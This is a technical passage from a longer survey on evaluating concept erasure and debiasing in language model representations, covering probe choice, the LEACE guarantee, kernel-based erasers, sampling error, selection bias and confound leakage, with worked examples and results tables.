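*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used description length to re-examine debiasing methods that had appeared successful. These methods are meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts in tasks such as natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "no" and "nobody" often accompany contradictions, so a model can score well by detecting these words.

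The debiasing methods first train a weak model that relies on the shortcut. Debiased focal loss, one of these methods, then multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the weak model's probability for the correct answer. Examples that the shortcut solves count for less, and a larger γ strengthens the effect. Earlier researchers judged such methods by accuracy on test sets where the shortcut fails. Accuracy rose, which suggested that the models had learned more robust features.

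Mendelson and Belinkov instead trained a linear probe to test whether the models' internal representations still encoded the shortcut, such as a negative word in the second sentence. They balanced the two classes, so the majority baseline was 50%. The table compares ordinary BERT models with the debiased models that did best on the harder test sets. SNLI and MNLI are inference datasets, and "word overlap" means that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first.

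| Shortcut and dataset | Model | Accuracy on harder test set | Compression | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words, SNLI | Ordinary | 80.5% | 3.48 | 92.9% |
| Negative words, SNLI | Debiased | 82.9% | 5.24 | 95.4% |
| Word overlap, MNLI | Ordinary | 38.9% | 3.2 | 88.8% |
| Word overlap, MNLI | Debiased | 75.3% | 4.8 | 93.6% |

In both cases the debiased model relied less on the shortcut in its predictions, but a probe could extract the shortcut more easily from its representations. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further. Improvement on the harder tests correlated positively with compression in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, although each correlation covered only six to eight models. On SNLI, however, two debiased models had lower compression for word overlap than the ordinary one.

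The result contradicts what the harder test sets had suggested about the representations, but it is consistent with probe accuracy, which mostly rose as well. The change was easier to see in compression than in probe accuracy, which was already 92.9% for negative words on SNLI and had little room to rise.

The compression figures are best used to compare models. A BERT model with random weights had a compression of 1.47 for negative words on SNLI, although its probe was right only 59.8% of the time. A calibrated probe with that accuracy would compress the labels much less. One possible explanation is that the uniform code was in bits and the online code in natural-log units, which would put the value for no compression at about 1.44 rather than 1. This mismatch in units would not change the order of the models.

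*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same pattern with other methods. All of them except the paper's own, DCT, made several shortcuts easier to extract than they are in an ordinary BERT model.

### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the question that the researcher wants to answer:

| Question | Suitable score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How often can a probe name the correct class, beyond a constant guess? | D_S | It can be 0 despite leakage |
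| Can a probe tell the classes apart when one is much more common? | Balanced accuracy or AUC | Balanced accuracy needs a suitable threshold or weighted training |
| Is there evidence of any remaining information? | Saving in cross-entropy, from the best of several probes | Overconfident probabilities can hide it |
| How much can a particular type of probe extract? | Usable information for that family | Poor training leads to an underestimate |
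| How many examples does a probe need to find the concept? | Online codelength or compression | A long code does not prove removal |

Researchers who save the probe's probabilities for every test example can compute D_S, balanced accuracy, AUC and the saving in cross-entropy from the same run, but the online code requires retraining the probe on each portion of the data. None of these scores measures whether the concept remains detectable among examples with the same task label, such as biographies of nurses, unless researchers compute it separately within each task class.

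## How the score depends on the probe's capacity and family

Two probes trained on the same edited vectors can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the concept is still there. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, whereas a neural network can also use absolute values, products and more complicated combinations. How many of these combinations a network learns to use depends on its size and training. A theorem states exactly which edits leave nothing for a linear probe to find, but to check for what nonlinear probes can find, researchers mostly have to try several.

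### What the LEACE theorem guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that two conditions are equivalent:

- The average vector is the same in every class of the concept.
- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss we choose.

A linear predictor gives each vector x a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the share of wrong answers is not.

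The step from equal averages to useless linear predictors is short:

1. If the average vector is the same in every class, the average score is also the same in every class. Call it s.
2. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least the loss of giving everyone in that class the score s.
3. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess of s, which in turn does no better than the best constant guess.

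For the other direction, take a concept with two classes and cross-entropy as the loss. Start from the best constant guess, where all weights are zero, and let p be the share of class 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two classes. If the averages differ, moving the weights slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant guess.

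We can therefore check linear guardedness without a probe, by comparing the average vectors of the classes. LEACE makes these averages equal on the training data, and on new examples they differ slightly by chance. A low score from a linear probe after LEACE confirms that the code works and that the training averages carry over to new data, but little else.

### Equal means with unequal spread

Suppose that a single number z carries all the information about gender. It is normally distributed with mean 0 for both men and women, but its variance is 1 for men and 9 for women. Men and women are equally common. Values far from zero mostly belong to women, but LEACE would not change z because the two means are equal.

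| Probe | Rule | Men correct | Women correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on z | Probability of 50% for everyone | – | – | 50% |
| Best single threshold | "Woman" if z is above 1.57 | 94.2% | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| Best rule on the absolute value | "Woman" if z is above 1.57 or below −1.57 | 88.4% | 60.0% | 74.2% |

The two bell curves cross at z = ±1.57, where z² = (9/4) ln 3. Men are more common between these points and women are more common outside them. Guessing the more common group is right 74.2% of the time, and no rule can do better.

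The theorem concerns loss, so a linear rule can still beat the majority baseline on accuracy, as the single threshold does by 12 points. A linear score that crosses zero at 1.57 keeps falling as z falls. Half of all women have negative z, and the further below zero they are, the more confidently the predictor classifies them as men. These mistakes add at least as much loss as the correct answers remove. Logistic regression minimizes the loss, so with enough data its weight on z shrinks towards zero and its accuracy stays near 50%.

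Avitan and colleagues say that after LEACE, no linear classifier exceeds majority-class accuracy, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. If researchers tune a linear probe's threshold on validation data, its accuracy can rise above that baseline even after a flawless LEACE edit. Someone who expected a guarantee on accuracy would then look for a nonexistent bug.

For this example, a nonlinear probe with two hidden units is enough to compute the absolute value of z. One unit passes on positive values and the other flips the sign of negative ones. The task gets harder when z is one direction among 4,096, because the network first has to learn that direction.

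### What a small network finds after LEACE

Real representations contain a lot of this leftover signal. Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to three concepts in 13 language models, then trained a network with 128 hidden units. On average, the network scored 18 to 19 points above the majority baseline.

They also tested how much of the remainder came from differences in spread between the classes. For each concept, they computed each class's covariance matrix, which records how its vectors vary in every direction. They subtracted one matrix from the other, found the two directions in which the classes' spread differed most, and removed those directions entirely. The table gives averages over the 13 models. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and safety is a label on responses to users' prompts.

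| Concept | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy after LEACE | After removing two more directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

For sycophancy, almost everything the probe had found lay along those two directions. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 92.0% to the baseline of 55.1%. This resembles the example with z, although removing a direction deletes everything along it, including any signal that has nothing to do with spread. For gender in the same model, accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 81.5%. Avitan and colleagues report that removing more than two directions reduced leakage no further and began to harm the control concepts. The remaining gender signal was therefore either spread thinly over many directions or of a different kind.

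Classes can differ in ways that neither means nor variances capture. Suppose an edited value z is −1 or +1 with equal probability for men. For women, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of (z, z²) is the same for both. The LEACE theorem then implies that no quadratic predictor of gender can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, even though z always determines the gender.

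The steering edit MiMiC matches both means and covariances, but Simai and colleagues note that edits of this kind do not guarantee nonlinear guardedness. Each further property that an edit equalizes defeats a larger family of probes:

| What is equal in all classes | Probes that cannot beat a constant guess in loss | What can still reveal the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Linear | Differences in spread |
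| Means and covariances | Linear and quadratic | Differences in the shape of the distribution |
| The whole distribution | All | Nothing |

LEACE uses a formula to achieve the first row on its training data. Simai and colleagues prove that an autoencoder reaches the last row, which covers all predictors, if its code is independent of the concept. If the decoder can also reconstruct the input perfectly, the code keeps all other information. But training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to meet these conditions, so they support their claim of erasure by running nonlinear probes and dependence tests on held-out data.

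The amount that a small network finds also depends on the data. After LEACE, Avitan and colleagues' probe averaged only 6.4 points above the baseline across the 40 CelebA attributes, and it scored at the baseline for 16 of them. Photographs may contain less nonlinear signal than text. The low scores could also arise because the probe had only 1,200 training images, compared with 7,200 texts, and because many of the attributes are so imbalanced that accuracy can't rise far above the baseline.

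### When the eraser has the stronger probe

Avitan and colleagues use a fresh probe that is smaller than the one inside their own eraser, MANCE, and train it for fewer steps. This hardly matters for the LEACE results, because if a weak probe scores 18 points above the baseline, the leakage is at least that large.

The mismatch matters more for MANCE itself, because its scores are close to the baseline. Over 60 rounds, MANCE moves the vectors so that a larger internal network fails. A smaller fresh probe with a quarter of the training steps is unlikely to detect what the larger network couldn't. A more demanding test would use a fresh probe at least as large as the internal one, trained for at least as many steps, and preferably of a different design.

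The fresh probe's shorter training may handicap it more than its smaller size. In the largest of the 13 models, each vector has 5,376 numbers, so the probe's first layer alone has 688,128 weights, far more than it needs to memorize the 7,200 training examples. The probe is limited by how far 200 steps can move those weights from their random starting point, and by the rule that stops training once the validation score no longer improves.

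After LEACE and the removal of two more directions, the probe's accuracy for sycophancy equaled the majority baseline to three decimal places in 12 of the 13 models. A probe that followed faint or false patterns would rarely land exactly on the baseline, so it probably guessed the most common class for every text. A probe would do this if no information were left, but also if it were undertrained. The earlier result for gender in Gemma-3-12B, where a second probe found a signal that the first had missed, shows that undertraining does occur.

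Using one fixed probe for all erasers may favor nonlinear ones. A linear eraser such as LEACE can delete or stretch directions, but it can't fold or shuffle the vectors along the directions it keeps, so the patterns that survive are about as simple as they were before the edit. A nonlinear eraser can rearrange the vectors so that the same information takes a more complicated form. MANCE, for example, can move a vector in each round by up to a tenth of the average distance to its neighbors, and over 60 rounds these moves could add up to about six times that distance. A nonlinear eraser may then score better than a linear one on a small probe because the information has become harder to find.

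### Batteries of probes

The obvious remedy is to train several kinds of probe and report the highest score. Akbari and colleagues do this for Obliviator and for the methods they compare it with. They criticize earlier studies for relying on the default neural network of a popular software library, and instead run ten probes on each set of edited vectors:

- Three are neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, identical except for the random seed.
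- Seven are support vector machines with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, each with different settings.

An RBF kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as

exp(−γ × squared distance).

The machine classifies a new vector by its similarity to selected training examples. The setting γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two vectors at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.88 if γ is 0.5, but only 0.08 if γ is 10. With a high γ, each training example affects only nearby vectors, so the boundary between the classes can be intricate. The setting C controls how heavily the machine penalizes mistakes on the training data. The seven machines use values of γ from 0.5 to 10 and of C from 1 to 10.

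For given settings, training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a standard solver finds the best solution wherever it starts. If the probe still fails, either its kernel and settings do not suit the pattern or it had too few examples. Training a neural network has no such guarantee, so a network may fail only because training stopped at a poor solution. Akbari and colleagues therefore repeat the training with three seeds.

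Only this variety of probes exposed the leak in the simplified version of Obliviator mentioned earlier, which used a single encoder with four hidden layers instead of many steps. All three neural networks scored at chance on its output, but the support vector machine with γ and C both set to 10 found the concept. Training the networks with more random seeds might not have helped, since all three had failed.

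The networks caught up only after Obliviator's refinement step had compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions. The compression couldn't have added information about gender, and the step is designed to exclude new features that correlate with the concept. Akbari and colleagues found that reducing the dimension often raised probe accuracy. Any battery of probes can test for this with little extra effort by training each probe once on the full edited vectors and once on a compressed version.

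The same reasoning applies to short codes. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on 6,000 examples, could not predict the concept from an erased code of four numbers. That failure is better evidence of removal than the same failure on a code of thousands of numbers would be.

More complex probes did not always detect more leakage. Akbari and colleagues also tried networks with five hidden layers and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 15, 20 or 25. On the biographies, with vectors from BERT, the original ten probes consistently revealed more leakage than these deeper networks and forests. A deeper network can express more rules but can also be harder to train, so theoretical capacity is a poor guide to which probe will detect the most leakage.

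Reporting the highest score from a battery of ten probes tends to overstate leakage slightly, because each score is noisy. Similar probes also tend to miss the same information, so ten runs may amount to only two or three independent tests. The seven support vector machines in this battery use the same type of kernel that Obliviator uses to measure dependence while it edits, though with different settings, so the neural networks and forests are a more independent check. Simai and colleagues also add other probes to their main ones.

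### What training accuracy can add

Probe scores normally come from held-out data, because a probe can memorize its training labels. Akbari and colleagues also measured training accuracy, because even a flexible probe should struggle to separate the training examples if the vectors of men and women overlap closely enough. They trained their five-layer network at successive stages of the erasure. Training and test accuracy both fell as the erasure went on, and training accuracy ended near chance.

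They see this as stronger evidence than a low test score alone. A network with a low test score may have learned a rule that did not generalize, but one with a low training score did not find a rule even for the examples it was trained on. They also prefer this check to the two-dimensional plots that many papers use to show overlap, because the plotting methods often distort distances and the separation between groups.

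With finitely many examples in a high-dimensional space, some probe can almost always memorize the labels, even if the vectors and labels are independent. The test result therefore depends on choosing a network that is flexible enough to detect a real relationship between them, but not so flexible that it memorizes the labels.

A low training score may also mean that the network cannot fit the edited vectors for reasons unrelated to gender. For example, the edit may have shrunk all the differences between vectors, making training too slow to use them. Training the network on random labels helps to check for this. If it can memorize random labels on the edited vectors, it can separate individual examples and should be able to memorize the real labels too. If it can memorize neither, its failure on the real labels is little evidence about gender, and the next things to try would be rescaling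 the vectors and training for longer.

### Protection against one kernel

An eraser can prevent a whole family of nonlinear probes from predicting a concept while probes from another family still can. *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends a linear eraser to nonlinear ones using kernels. A kernel is a shortcut for mapping each vector to a long list of features and working linearly with them. The method trains a classifier to predict the concept from these features, and trains an eraser against it to find directions whose removal makes the classifier fail.

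The method could protect a concept from classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser, but not from other nonlinear classifiers. The paper concluded that exhaustively erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept remained an open problem.

The example with unequal spread shows how this can happen. If we map each z to the features (z, z²), a linear classifier can use the second feature, because its average is 1 for men and 9 for women. LEACE, applied to these features, replaces the second one with its overall average of 5. Every vector becomes (z, 5), so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But z is unchanged, and a probe that squares it again gets back to 74.2% accuracy.

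Akbari and colleagues point out that, in general, linear erasure in a feature space protects only against linear classifiers in that same space. It would guarantee independence only if the mapped vectors were roughly normally distributed. Obliviator therefore aims for something harder, an edit that leaves the concept undetectable even if someone applies a new feature map to the result. In the example, such an edit would have to change z itself, so that squaring it no longer helps detect the concept.

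Evaluating with a probe that shares the eraser's kernel has much the same problem as evaluating with the eraser's internal probe, because the edit was designed to make such probes fail. A low score is more informative when the evaluation includes at least one probe family that was not used in the edit.

### How several linear classes can reveal a concept

Linear guardedness is also weaker than it seems against linear classifiers that predict something other than the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) studied this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* for log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities. Logistic regression is the two-class case. In their paper, a concept is guarded if a log-linear model cannot predict it directly from the vectors.

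"Log-linear Guardedness and Its Implications" studies vectors from which a log-linear probe cannot predict the concept. It shows that if a log-linear model is trained on these vectors for another task with two classes, the concept cannot be recovered from the model's predictions, under certain assumptions. With more than two classes, it is possible to construct log-linear models whose predictions reveal the concept.

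The number z again provides an example. Take a classifier with three classes and these linear scores:

- Left: −z − 1.57
- Middle: 0
- Right: z − 1.57

The classifier chooses the class with the highest score, which is "middle" if z lies between −1.57 and 1.57, and "left" or "right" otherwise. Someone who sees only the chosen class can guess "man" for "middle" and "woman" for the other two, and be right 74.2% of the time. Each score is linear, and no linear predictor of gender has a lower loss than a constant guess, but choosing the highest score and grouping "left" with "right" gives a rule on the absolute value of z.

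Bias in Bios has 28 professions, so a linear profession classifier divides the space into as many as 28 regions. Even after a perfect LEACE edit, men could predominate in some regions and women in others. A linear gender probe would not detect this, but a second test would, by training the profession classifier on the edited vectors and measuring how well the professions it assigns predict gender. Some of that predictive power may come from the correlation between profession and gender in the true labels.

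### Why no list of probes can certify removal

Adding more probe families to a battery makes a low score more convincing, but no finite list of probes can prove that the concept is gone. For any such list, some edits keep all the information and still make every probe on it fail.

Suppose that a feature takes values evenly between 0 and 1, with all men below 0.5 and all women above it. A single threshold classifies everyone correctly. Now suppose we cut each half into 500 equal slices and rearrange them so that slices of men and women alternate. This loses no information, because moving the slices back restores every original value, but the best single threshold now classifies only 50.1% of people correctly.

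A more flexible probe could still learn this pattern from 7,200 training examples, because about seven fall in each slice. But if the range is cut into a million slices, more than 99% of them contain no training example, and a probe that relies on similarity to nearby examples can do little better than guess. A probe that checks whether the slice number is odd or even would still be right every time, but nobody would include it in a battery without already knowing how the eraser worked.

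Encryption is an extreme case of the same idea, as the eavesdropper in the work of Xu and colleagues showed. In both cases, the edit leaves the mutual information between vector and concept unchanged. Akbari and colleagues make this point about their own method. An eraser applies a fixed function, so shuffling examples between the two groups may be reversible and is not enough to remove the information. An edit removes it only by making the two groups' distributions match.

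Simply rescaling the vectors can lower a fixed measurement of leakage without removing any information. Simai and colleagues prove this for the kernel measure of dependence that Obliviator minimizes. With a fixed kernel, multiplying every vector by a smaller and smaller positive number shrinks the measured dependence towards zero but does not change the mutual information. A support vector machine with a fixed γ has the same problem. At γ = 10, two vectors 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.08. If the edit makes all distances a hundred times smaller, their similarity rises to 0.9998, and the machine can barely separate any two vectors.

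Shrinkage is easy to correct by rescaling the vectors before probing, or by choosing γ according to the typical distance between examples. A million shuffled slices would be harder to correct, but erasers are unlikely to produce anything so extreme by accident, because neural networks tend to learn fairly smooth functions from limited data. However, an eraser that trains against a probe gets the same reward for hiding a concept from the probe as for removing it. The neural networks could not recover the concept from one encoder's output but a support vector machine could, which suggests that partial hiding happens in practice.

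A convincing claim of removal therefore needs both results from a range of probes and an argument about the edit. For a linear eraser, the argument can be that the eraser cannot shuffle vectors in this way. For a nonlinear eraser, the argument must explain why the class distributions should match, and a direct test for dependence can support it.

### Strong probes and simple probes

Researchers who use probes to study what a network has learned often argue that a weaker probe is better, although so far a stronger one has always seemed better. They say a very flexible probe might learn the task by itself, so its success would tell us little about the representation.

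Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they create a control task in which every distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. They define

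probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity suggests that the probe relies on something that is easy to find in the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for the language model ELMo were not selective. Dropout, a common way to limit a network's complexity, did not make neural-network probes more selective, but some other restrictions did. Voita and Titov's random tags were a control task of this kind, and the probe's selectivity in that experiment was −2.6 points.

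*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues instead for using the best-performing probe, however complex. This conflicts with Hewitt and Liang's position less than it seems to, because the two address different questions. Hewitt and Liang are concerned with how easily a simple classifier can extract a property from a representation, while the paper is about whether the representation contains that information at all.

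Someone who wants to know whether a concept is gone needs the strongest probes available. Low selectivity doesn't show that the concept has been removed. Suppose a probe predicts gender from edited vectors with 70% accuracy on balanced data and reaches 68% on a control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 2 points. But the probe can still identify the gender of new people far more often than chance, and an employer with the same vectors could identify applicants' gender the same way, regardless of how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own learning.

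Control tasks can still show how a probe recovers a concept. The PAN16 tweets come from 436 users. If tweets by the same users appear in both the training and the test data, a probe could learn to recognize users and associate each one with a gender. Training the probe on a randomly assigned gender for each user would test this. A probe that predicts the random genders well on held-out tweets must be recognizing users, and its accuracy on the real genders may then overstate how well it would predict the gender of users outside the training data.

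Simple probes make sense when the edited vectors go to a single linear layer, as when INLP edits them just before a classifier's last layer. A stronger probe could detect information that the layer cannot use. If the layer has more than two classes, researchers should also test how well its predictions reveal the concept. If the edited vectors go to a deep network or to the public, nobody knows in advance how complicated a rule the recipient can apply, so a simple probe's score offers little reassurance.

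## Sampling error, data splits and selection effects

Even the strongest probe gives only an estimate of leakage. The reported score depends on which examples happen to be in the test set, how the researchers split the data, and which of several scores they choose to report. Each of these can change it by a point or more, which is a lot when the claim is that almost no leakage remains.

### How much a score varies by chance

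Suppose a probe is right with probability p on new examples. If the n test examples are independent of each other, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The table uses p = 0.5, and a baseline of 53.7% or 53.9% for gender gives almost the same figures.

| Test examples | Standard error | 95% interval | Examples that make up 0.5 points |
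|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points | 1.5 |
| 2,400 | 1.0 points | ±2.0 points | 12 |
| 38,400 | 0.26 points | ±0.5 points | 192 |

Avitan and colleagues test on 2,400 texts for each language model and concept, and on 300 images for each CelebA attribute. They count accuracy as "at chance" if it is within 0.5 points of the majority baseline, but these test sets are far too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. They would need about 38,000 test examples to measure accuracy to within half a point.

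The formula doesn't describe the error in D_S for a probe that gives the same answer for every text. If that answer is the most common class, the probe's accuracy equals the majority baseline exactly, because both figures come from the same test set. If an edit has removed all information about gender, but the probe has learned false patterns from the training data and answers "woman" for half of the biographies, it will be right 50% of the time on average, which is 3.9 points below the baseline of 53.9%. Although no gender information remains in either case, the 0.5-point criterion would classify the edit as at chance if the probe always answered "man", but almost never if it answered "woman" half the time.

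For safety, for example, where the baseline is 51.0%, Obliviator's reported scores for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B are 0.7 or 0.8 points below the baseline. A coin flip would average 1.0 point below it. The published count of "at chance" scores excludes all four, although each is within sampling error of what a useless probe would score. Reporting an interval around each score would be more informative than counting how many scores fall inside a narrow band.

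### Choosing among several scores

Researchers often compute many scores and report one of them. If they choose it by looking at the test results, the choice biases the reported score.

Taking the maximum over several probes inflates the leakage score. If ten probes have the same true accuracy and independent errors of 1 point each, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With three probes, the excess is about 0.8 points. Probes that share a test set tend to make the same mistakes, so the real excess is usually smaller. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest probe on validation data and reporting only that probe's test score.

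Reporting the minimum score across an eraser's steps pushes the score down. Avitan and colleagues run MANCE for 60 rounds and evaluate every step on the test split. For each surgicality budget, they then report the step within it that has the smallest |D_S|. They use the validation split only to stop the probes' training early, so they choose the step and score it on the same test data.

To estimate the possible size of this effect, suppose every step really leaks 2 points and the standard error is 1 point. A single step then has about a 6% chance of scoring within 0.5 points of the baseline. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one step does so is nearly half among ten steps and 98% among 60. In practice, the errors of neighboring steps are strongly correlated because the vectors change little from one round to the next, so 60 steps are equivalent to far fewer independent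 tries. But unlike random error, the bias doesn't average out over many settings, because it has the same direction in each.

Selection also favors erasers with many steps over LEACE, which produces one edit and has one chance to score well. Selection can't explain why MANCE reduces gender leakage from about 20 points to almost nothing, but it could account for part of a difference of a point or two. The effect could be larger on CelebA, where the standard error is almost three times as large.

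A separate selection split would solve the problem. Researchers would choose the step on that split, then train a new probe on the chosen step and score it once on the untouched test split. The reported leakage would probably rise a little, and the usual confidence interval would apply again. Avitan and colleagues could do this without new data by using half of their 2,400 validation texts to stop the probes and the other half to choose the step. With 1,200 texts, the standard error of the selection scores would be 1.4 points, so they might choose a slightly worse step, but its reported score would be unbiased.

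Simai and colleagues train each neural-network probe three times and take the highest accuracy as the leakage. They also train each eraser with five random seeds and report the seed with the best trade-off, measured as task accuracy minus leakage. Taking the highest probe accuracy raises the reported leakage and choosing the best seed tends to lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

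### Scores below the baseline

A probe that guesses both classes at random will usually score somewhat below the majority baseline. Much lower scores need another explanation. Avitan and colleagues tested a variant of their method that can move vectors in any direction. After this edit, a fresh probe for safety in Llama-3.2-1B had an accuracy of 45.3%, which is 5.7 points below the baseline. Even a probe that always named the less common class would have scored 49.0%, almost four standard errors higher. Among the steps within budget, this was the one closest to the baseline.

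An accuracy far below the baseline means that the probe learned a pattern from the training vectors that is reversed in the test vectors. Avitan and colleagues describe the resulting negative scores as "over-erasing", but an edit can't remove more than all of the information. They do not investigate the cause of the reversal. The edit may have pushed the training vectors too far and the test vectors not far enough.

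A mistake in the order of the steps is certain to produce such a reversal. Suppose researchers equalize the class means on all their data and only then split it. Let f be the share of examples in the training part, and let d_train and d_test be the differences between the average vectors of men and women in each part. If both parts have the same gender proportions, the difference over all the data is a weighted average of the two, and the edit has made it zero:

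f · d_train + (1 − f) · d_test = 0.

Therefore

d_test = −(f / (1 − f)) · d_train.

Even when concept removal makes the average vectors of men and women equal over the whole dataset, they will differ slightly in the training part by chance. The averages in the test part must then differ in the opposite direction, and by four times as much if the training part holds 80% of the examples. If a probe learns "higher values mean man" from the training part, higher values will mean woman in the test part.

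A difference this small may seem harmless, but it adds up over hundreds of dimensions. Take N vectors of d independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance and no information about gender. A probe that assigns each vector to the nearer class average then has an expected test accuracy of about

Φ(−√((d/N) · f/(1 − f))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 12,000 vectors of 768 numbers and an 80% training share, that is 31%. A result of 31% would at least alert the researchers to the problem. It would be worse if some real leakage remained, because the two effects could cancel and give a score of 50%, which looks like perfect erasure.

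The remedy is to split the data first and fit the eraser only on the training part, as Avitan and colleagues do. Erasure then makes the class means equal in the training part, and any difference between them in the test part is random instead of opposite to something the probe has learned.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings and want to exclude the influence of a confound, a variable related to both the recordings and what they want to predict. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019) studied how to handle confounds in such analyses. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, had to control for the length of their names. For every split, it fitted a regression from name length to brain data on the training set only, then subtracted the regression's predictions from both the training and test sets.

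### Edits that use the concept label

That subtraction requires the name length of every test item. An eraser that works in the same way needs the concept label of every vector it edits, which creates a different risk because the eraser can write the label into the vector. An eraser that uses only the vector can't add information about the concept, though it can make existing information easier to find.

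*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) showed how easily this happens with confound regression, which predicts each feature from the confound with a linear model and keeps only the remainder. For a confound with two values, this amounts to subtracting each group's average. In the most extreme test, the confound was the same label that a classifier was then trained to predict, as in a leakage test.

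On data about a bank's customers, a small decision tree had an AUC of 0.75 before the removal and 0.98 after it. The edited features were almost identical to the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99. Hamdan and colleagues repeated the experiment after shuffling each feature, so that none contained any information about the label. The AUC was 0.52 without the removal and again 0.98 with it, so the signal must have come from the removal.

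A feature with only two values shows how this works. Suppose it is 1 for 500 of 1,000 men and for 510 of 1,000 women, and 0 for everyone else. The best possible probe is right 50.5% of the time. Subtracting each group's average gives:

| | Original value 0 | Original value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Women | −0.51 | 0.49 |

The two groups now have the same average, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But each of the four values belongs to only one gender, so a decision tree with a few thresholds can identify everyone's gender. Hamdan and colleagues found this pattern in a dataset on heart disease, where a decision tree needed 117 nodes to reach an AUC of 0.74 before the removal and only five to reach 0.99 afterward.

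Features with many values can also leak if their distribution is lopsided. A few extreme values pull a group's average towards them, so subtracting that average shifts the rest of the group the other way. In one simulation, Hamdan and colleagues added small clusters at opposite extremes for the two classes. AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.58 after removal, and by a similar amount on test data without the extreme values.

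Across ten public datasets, removing the label made nonlinear classifiers more accurate in many cases:

| Classifier | Datasets on which accuracy rose |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
| Random forest | 7 of 10 |
| Neural network | 7 of 10 |
| Support vector machine with RBF kernel | 5 of 10 |

Weaker confounds, whose correlation with the label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, raised performance on five of the ten datasets. Hamdan and colleagues also report a clinical case in which removing depression as a confound led to an overestimate of how well speech can predict attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

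These experiments used tabular data, not the hidden states of language models, which rarely take only two values. But some networks have units that output exactly zero for many inputs. If an edit subtracts one average for men and another for women, those zeros become two distinct numbers, one for each gender.

The edits' use of labels may also explain why steering made the original gender easier to read in the experiments of Simai and colleagues. Like activation addition, MiMiC raised the accuracy of fresh probes, from 78.1% to 89.1%, and mean matching, which shifts one group's average onto the other's, raised it to 93.8%. An edit that pushes each state towards the opposite gender has to treat men's and women's states differently, and a fresh probe can detect that difference. Simai and colleagues do not test this explanation.

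Hamdan and colleagues' shuffling test would also work for erasers. Researchers can shuffle the vectors so that they no longer match their labels, then run the eraser and train a fresh probe. If the probe beats the baseline by more than sampling error, the eraser has added the signal. But the test can miss leakage. In a simulated regression task, Hamdan and colleagues found none with shuffled features, even though confound removal had leaked the confound into the original features.

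If the labels are unavailable in deployment, a leakage score computed with true labels also describes a procedure that nobody will run.

### Does leakage carry over to new samples?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, asked whether the leakage that Elazar and Goldberg had found after adversarial training was specific to the tweets in their study. They retested the networks that predict whether a tweet mentions another user, with gender and age, but not race, as the concepts.

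They retrained the networks and attackers on the PAN16 tweets and held out 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They applied the same attackers to other collections: tweets by 100 newly chosen authors, tweets that crowd workers had labeled by gender, and blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts from an earlier dataset. The classes were balanced, so chance was 50%.

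| Test data | Age, ordinary training | Age, adversarial training | Gender, ordinary training | Gender, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Crowd-labeled tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
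| Social media posts | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

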